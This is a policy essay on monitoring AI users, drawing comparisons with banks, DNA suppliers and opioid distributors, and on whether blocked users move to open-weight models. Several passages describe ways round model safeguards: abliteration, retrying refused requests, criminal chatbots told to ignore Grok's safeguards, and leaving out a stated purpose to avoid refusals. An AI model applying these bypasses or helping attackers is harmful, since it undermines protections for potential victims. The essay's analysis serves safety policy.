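TD Bank was an extreme case, but virtually every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for money laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), a summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review. The review also found that fines had little effect on banks' share prices and may even have raised them. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against the company.

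Given this case, an auditor of an AI company should first find out what share of requests the company monitors, including those that come through new products and business partners. A company might catch all 300 test accounts on its main chatbot while missing everything on a newer service. The auditor should also check how long an account stays active after staff decide to ban it.

American regulators are proposing to concentrate on the worst failures. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule, proposed in April, under which regulators would generally act against a bank with a properly designed programme only if the bank had a "significant or systemic" failure in running it. Auditors also could not replace the bank's judgement with their own. The change could let banks spend less time on trivial faults and more on risky customers. TD Bank's failures would surely still count as systemic,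 but regulators might have less power to make a bank fix a problem while it was small.

Banks may also find it harder to learn who is behind a company. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. It is now preparing a rule on what banks must find out (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). OpenAI's "Know Your Business" checks face the same difficulty, because a properly registered company can still hide who controls it.

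### DNA made to order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence the customer supplies, and careful ones check both the order and the buyer. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also confirms the buyer's identity and institution and may ask about the purpose of the work. If the answers aren't convincing, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

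The US health department published guidance in 2010 on how suppliers of synthetic DNA should check their customers and expanded it in 2023, but the guidance is voluntary. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. The United States has no examiners who check how well they do it, as it does for banks.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the system in coordination with the FBI. As they report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers had disguised their orders, so the test measured how suppliers handle deception, not open requests. The suppliers broke no law, and a fragment isn't a working virus. But with 36 failures out of 38,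 the weakness was clearly in the whole system rather than in a few careless companies.

In another test, Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The improvement is encouraging, but the earlier failure also supports Feldman and colleagues' case for checking the customer.

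There doesn't seem to be an industry-wide estimate of what screening costs. The software is fairly cheap, and the non-profit IBBIS gives some away. Specialists' time is more expensive and makes up a growing share of the cost of an order as the price of DNA falls. As long as screening is voluntary, a supplier that skips it can undercut competitors that screen.

The rules have been slow to change. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers that from 2025 they could buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen. The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 in its Biotech Act, which needs approval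 from the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

### Opioid painkillers

American drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies and hospitals. Since 1971 a federal regulation has required them to run a system for detecting suspicious orders of controlled drugs, including orders of unusual size or frequency, and to report any they find to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). If a pharmacy suddenly orders ten times its usual amount of oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, the distributor should report it.

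The duty did little to limit sales during the opioid epidemic. The Washington Post analysed the DEA's records and counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012. The Charleston Gazette-Mail found that distributors had sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia. The town had about 400 residents, so this was roughly 11,000 pills per resident each year.

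Some distributors reported almost no suspicious orders. According to the Justice Department, McKesson, one of the three largest, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. Others reported suspicious orders but shipped them anyway, sometimes sending the DEA a list at the end of the month. The regulation required distributors to report a suspicious order but didn't expressly require them to hold it. The DEA wrote to distributors in 2006 and 2007 to say they had to investigate such orders before shipping them, and a federal appeals court upheld that position in 2017.

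The DEA also made poor use of the reports it did get. Most went to its local offices, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency's national database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Distributors also had to send the DEA records of their opioid sales. Those records would have revealed the pharmacy in Kermit even if no distributor had reported its orders as suspicious.

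Early penalties were small for companies of this size. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017, and the second payment was less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue. The large sums came from lawsuits. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen completed a settlement with states and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to block suspicious orders, accept an outside monitor and set up a clearinghouse that combines their data, which makes it harder for a pharmacy to hide enormous orders by splitting them among the three.

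Stricter monitoring has harmed some patients. The New York Times reported in 2023 that pharmacists were struggling to get medicines for pain, anxiety and attention disorders because they had reached limits that distributors wouldn't disclose. It is unclear how many lives the monitoring has saved. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 40 percent between 2012 and 2020, but new medical guidelines and state laws contributed to the fall. Overdose deaths were much higher at the end of that period, largely because of illegally made fentanyl.

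OpenAI cut off the Tumbler Ridge account without telling the authorities, whereas the distributors reported customers but kept supplying them. A reporting law for AI would need to specify whom the company must tell and what it must do with the account. It would also need to send the reports to an agency with enough staff to read them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Industry | Duty to check customers | Who checks the companies | What it achieved | Main costs |
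|---|---|---|---|---|
| American banks | Verify identity, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones | Independent testers and government examiners | Useful evidence for investigators, but no proof that laundering fell | $14,000 to $21 million a year at 11 banks, and lost access for some customers |
| American DNA suppliers | Voluntary screening of orders and buyers | No routine government inspection | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the disguised influenza fragments | Specialists' time, and a price advantage for suppliers that don't screen |
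| American opioid distributors | Detect and report suspicious orders | The DEA, and since the 2022 settlement an outside monitor | Failed to prevent huge shipments, later effect unclear | Up to $21 billion in settlements, and shortages for some patients |

In banking and drug distribution, the government first made companies monitor their customers and then had to supervise the companies much more closely, mainly because dangerous customers are often profitable. An AI company has less incentive to keep a single fraudster who has a cheap subscription, but it could have a strong incentive to keep a reseller or a deployer with thousands of users. A law that made AI companies monitor their users would therefore soon need auditors as well.

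Supervision also failed for years in both industries, even though regulators had warned TD Bank and the DEA had the distributors' sales records. An AI regulator would need deadlines for fixing problems and penalties large enough to make delay expensive, or it too could collect evidence without acting on it.

Monitoring AI users is harder than monitoring these other customers. A launderer has to use a bank for every transfer, and a pharmacy has to place a new order whenever it runs out of pills, but someone planning an attack may need only a few answers from an AI system. Banks can count dollars, distributors can count pills, and a DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, but there is no similar measure for an ambiguous request like the one in the break-in example. A DNA supplier can also take a day to investigate an order, while an AI user expects an answer in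 seconds.

One advantage AI companies have over banks is that they can read a customer's whole request and the conversation around it. A bank usually sees only the names, the amount and perhaps a short note. The extra detail should help most with scams and other misuse that takes many messages, but it doesn't help once someone has downloaded a model.

The older checks can still work in some of those cases. Someone who gets biological advice from a downloaded model may need to order DNA, and a fraudster who uses one to write messages still has to move the victim's money. DNA suppliers and banks can stop them without knowing they used AI. The thief in the break-in example may not need to buy anything else, so the network's owner would have to rely on its own defences.

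## Do people who are blocked move to open-weight models?

Some blocked users do move to open-weight models, but nobody has measured how many. People who make sexual images of children have relied heavily on image models they can download, and some criminal chatbots run on open-weight language models. Many hackers still choose closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, even though the developer can monitor how they use them.

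### Why neither strategy reaches a downloaded model

A developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a developer that releases a model's parameters, or weights, permanently loses the ability to fix its safeguards as weaknesses appear or to withdraw it.

Users can remove a model's trained refusals by abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. Often they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

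Duties on developers may also miss these models. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where an American regulator would struggle to collect a fine. Some of their developers are also too small for most of the duties in California's SB 53, which start at $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

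Thresholds based on computing power have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 6 percent of the American one. Newer models may have used more. The EU AI Act also exempts open-source developers from some of its documentation duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

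Even a regulator with full authority over the developer would usually act too late. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A fine might make the developer more careful next time, but every existing copy would still work.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate for hacking, from October 2026, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The estimates are based on different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

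| Area | Tester and date | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Overall | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Overall | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

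How far open models appear to lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the tests used. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind in the company's published results. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, estimated the gap at eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores.

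It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's average lag in overall ability was about three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in May 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a shrinking gap on some long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any task in one difficult set. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 followed within months.

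A model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the leading models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks worked on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and required only one click from the victim.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models in both biology and hacking. Open-weight and closed models differ much more clearly in how often they refuse requests. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed model refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2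 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

Those refusal tests measure models as released, before anyone has tried to remove the refusals. They also cover general-purpose models, whereas specialised biological tools often have no safeguards. In one survey of 375 such tools, only 3 percent had any.

Cost and hardware somewhat limit who can use the best open-weight models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, which are far more powerful than a normal home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. The price is no obstacle for someone who can rent a server. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although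 V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### What offenders use

The strongest evidence that offenders use open models comes from sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The offenders discussed using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and the charity warned that they could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

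The same approach works for fake sexual images of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports finding almost 35,000 publicly downloadable add-ons that make an image model depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. About 96 percent of the add-ons depicted women. Someone with a good home computer could make an add-on in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photos.

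This is good evidence that open image models cause harm, but weaker evidence that blocked users move to them. Many of these people may never have used a closed model. The Grok case also shows that people who want abusive images will use a closed product when it lets them make those images easily.

Sellers of criminal chatbots use both open-weight and commercial models. WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other appeared to send its customers' requests to Grok with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. In *Malla* (2024), a study of 212 criminal services, Zilong Lin and colleagues also found that some used open models that don't refuse requests, while others bypassed the safeguards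 of commercial models.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model on someone else's servers can still leave a trail. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. It used a copy of the model on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing and running models, so Hugging Face could have blocked the attackers' access.

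The more ambitious hackers have often stayed with closed models. Those behind the 2025 spying campaign worked hard to deceive Claude, and the activist who attacked European parties in 2026 used stolen API keys. Both could have downloaded a free model instead. They may have preferred Claude because it was more capable or easier to set up, and both reasons would weaken as open models improve. This evidence probably understates the use of open models, because an attacker who ran models only on a home server would not appear in any company's threat report.

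### A formula for displacement

A simple formula shows how much of a ban's benefit displacement can remove:

Net reduction = b × (1 − d × r)

Here b is the share of harm that a company blocks, d is the share of blocked users who move to a substitute, and r is the harm they can do with the substitute as a fraction of what they could do with the original. Suppose misusers of a closed model would cause 100 units of harm and the company blocks 80 of them (b = 0.8). If half the blocked users move to an open model (d = 0.5) and can do 60 percent as much harm with it (r = 0.6), they cause 80 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24 units of harm, and the net reduction is 56 percent. If the open model is nearly as useful to them as the closed one (r = 0.9), they cause 36 units and the net reduction is 44 percent.

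| r, the harm the substitute allows | Net reduction if half of blocked users move | Net reduction if 90 percent move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 74% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 15% |

All of these rows use an assumed value of 0.8 for b. Blocking would achieve nothing only if every blocked user moved to an open model and lost nothing by moving, so open models don't by themselves make monitoring pointless.

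The averages can be misleading, though, because skilled users are probably both more likely to move and better able to use what they find. Suppose skilled users account for half of the blocked harm, and 90 percent of them move and remain 90 percent as harmful as before. Only 10 percent of the casual users move, and they remain 30 percent as harmful. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the net reduction in harm falls from 56 to 46 percent, and skilled users cause nearly all the displaced harm.

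Nobody has measured b or d for AI. Companies don't know how much misuse they miss, and their evidence about blocked users consists of individual cases, such as Zhipu's staff switching to another American company's model. A company could learn more by tracking the public activity of groups it has banned, for instance by checking whether a scam continues and which model now writes its messages.

Capability tests give a rough estimate of r for hacking, though it varies by task. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. That suggests an r of about 0.6.

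But an attacker may gain little from a partly completed attack. K3 finished the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven, which suggests an r of about 0.15. In another test, of attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, r would be zero, because K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

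These ratios probably understate the harm that displaced users can do, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which a real misuser would have faced. An open model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a better one that usually refuses, so r could exceed 1. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing attack code without a stated bad purpose, so the thief in the break-in example might avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose.

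### The methamphetamine crackdown of 1995

The best measurement of what happens after a sudden block comes from research on illegal drugs. In mid-1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the main ingredients of methamphetamine. They may have provided more than half of the ingredients American producers used. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009), using mostly Californian records from before and after the shutdown.

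| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | About 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55 percent. Reducing crime had been one of the usual arguments for such action, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in violent or property crime.

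A temporary effect can still be useful. If the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily to nothing over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A four-to-eight-month lead over open models could be similarly valuable if people use it well. For example, once a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, defenders have a few months to repair their systems before anyone can find such flaws with a downloaded model.

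The comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Methamphetamine producers needed new ingredients for every batch, so the authorities could disrupt them again. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, so cutting off the supply would affect only people who didn't yet have a copy. On the other hand, an old copy becomes less useful to a misuser each month as defenders improve, whereas a drug doesn't become less effective with age.

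### Tests before the weights are released

The developer's last chance to prevent misuse comes just before it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to assess the danger. Testers can give the model automated exams and tasks, ask experts to attack it, or run a trial comparing beginners who have AI with beginners who have only internet search. According to the paper, these methods are still immature, and testers often reveal little about how they used them.

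Users can train an open-weight model further after its release, so testing only the finished model isn't enough. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss on biological tasks with a web browser and on hacking contests with programming tools. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

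This is a much stronger test than checking whether the original model refuses. Its weakness is that it compares each new model with those already available. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can become large without any release failing the test. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this.

Chinese developers have sometimes left time for tests before releasing a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American testers reported that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Their governments could warn people but had no evident power to make Moonshot wait. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights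 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's Firefox results two months later suggest that the model remained very useful to attackers.

Two weeks is also a short time to repair a safeguard, let alone millions of computers. If the developer offered the model only through its own service for longer, it could monitor early users, learn how people misuse the model, and cancel the open-weight release if the results were bad enough.

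Developers may be able to leave dangerous biological knowledge out of a model altogether. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training, and removing the text didn't measurably harm its other abilities. But it could still use dangerous information included in a request, for instance from a web search. The method is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw requires most of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

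A legal duty to test models before release would be easiest to enforce against companies with staff or customers in the country that imposes it. Current American policy does little to require such testing. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reported that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face, where CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2. These sites could refuse to host the most dangerous models, ask users to identify themselves before downloading one, and remove versions altered for abuse.

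Removing a popular model works badly. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, and other users soon offered copies on the same site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned add-ons that depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned add-ons to Hugging Face. This is one of the few documented cases of displacement in AI, although 404 Media couldn't show how many people stopped making or using the add-ons because of the ban.

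Removal may work better against an obscure add-on than a famous model, because fewer people have copies. It also makes abusive tools harder for casual users to find. If all the large hosts shared digital fingerprints of banned files, as platforms already do for sexual images of children, uploaders would have more trouble moving from one host to another. But someone can change a model's fingerprint by slightly altering its weights.

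The law has focused on the images rather than the tools that make them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid complaint from the person shown, but it doesn't apply to the model that made them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to have a system for receiving complaints about illegal content and to act on them, but a general-purpose model is rarely illegal in itself. The British government went further in 2025 with a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. That is a sensible place to draw the line, because such a tool has no innocent use, while a duty to remove every model that criminals might use would cover almost all models.

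### Identity checks at cloud companies

Because the largest open models need expensive chips, many users rent computing power, and the company that owns the chips can ask who they are. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that American cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. A company would calculate how many operations each customer had run from the chip-hours it already bills for. It would verify customers above a threshold, keep records on them, and report those who matched a high-risk profile to the government. Rented computing power can be cut off at any time, unlike an exported chip.

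The proposal would do little to stop someone from misusing a downloaded model, and it wasn't meant to. It covers customers who train advanced models and leaves customers who only run them to later work. Running a model or training away its refusals takes far less computing than training an advanced one. A simulated attack that costs $1.19 looks the same on a bill as any other small job. A threshold low enough to include the attacker would also include huge numbers of students and small businesses.

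The US Commerce Department proposed broader checks in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers, whatever they used the service for, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

The proposal has since stalled. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting rules. The identity checks rest on an older order he signed in January 2021, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. As written, the checks also would not have applied to Americans, so a domestic fraudster could have rented a server without being checked.

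If such checks worked, they would slow some misusers but not stop them. Someone who refused to show identification could still run a smaller model at home, which Epoch AI estimates would be up to a year behind the leading models. Others could use a stolen card or a cloud company abroad. The checks would probably help most after a crime, when the police could trace a server to a verified customer. They would also be less intrusive than monitoring a chatbot, because nobody would read the customer's requests.

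Companies that run open models for customers can monitor what customers do more closely, but some compete by promising not to. *How far behind are open models* mentions that researchers who want to keep their test questions secret use hosts that retain no data. A criminal can choose the same hosts. A rule for these companies would need to make them screen requests as well as identify customers, and it would raise the same privacy problems as monitoring by the developer.

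### The case for open release and the case for limits

Open-weight models offer more privacy than a closed developer can promise, because users can run them without their requests ever leaving their own computers. A hospital that can't let Anthropic store its records for 30 days can run an open-weight model in its own building. It can also adapt the model to its work and keep using the same version for years, while a closed developer may change or withdraw a product at any time.

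Researchers also need open-weight models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or tries to explain how they work, because their developers reveal too little about them. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Without open weights, outsiders would know less about how easily someone can defeat a safeguard.

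Open models also protect people from the mistakes of user monitoring. A security tester who loses a Claude account by mistake can finish the job with GLM-5.3, and so can a programmer who is blocked because of their nationality. The ability to switch makes wrongful bans less harmful, but it also makes justified bans less effective. A government that cut off access to open models would need to be much more confident that companies were banning the right people.

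Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reported. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which often run old software, but Delangue's argument fits technology companies that can repair their systems quickly.

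The main argument for limits is that release is permanent. A closed developer that misjudges a risk can add a filter the next day, but the developer of an open model can't correct the mistake. Its decision also affects every other company's safeguards. SecureBio argues that even the strongest closed safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free. That claim is too strong for hacking, where the best closed models still have a clear lead, but it could be right for biological weapons if an open model became capable enough to meet an attacker's needs. A better closed model would then add little danger.

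Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes judging each release by the model's ability and whether it would be safe under current conditions. It suggests that AI institutes share intelligence with bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers already assess new technologies. Most models could then be released immediately, while one that gave serious help with a pandemic weapon would stay closed.

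Hacking falls between these cases because people can repair software. A developer could keep a highly capable hacking model on its own servers for several months, give defenders early access, and publish the weights once the defenders had fixed the most important flaws. Researchers would have to wait, and a rival abroad might publish first. A government could require the delay only from developers under its jurisdiction, so it would need an agreement with China to cover today's leading models.
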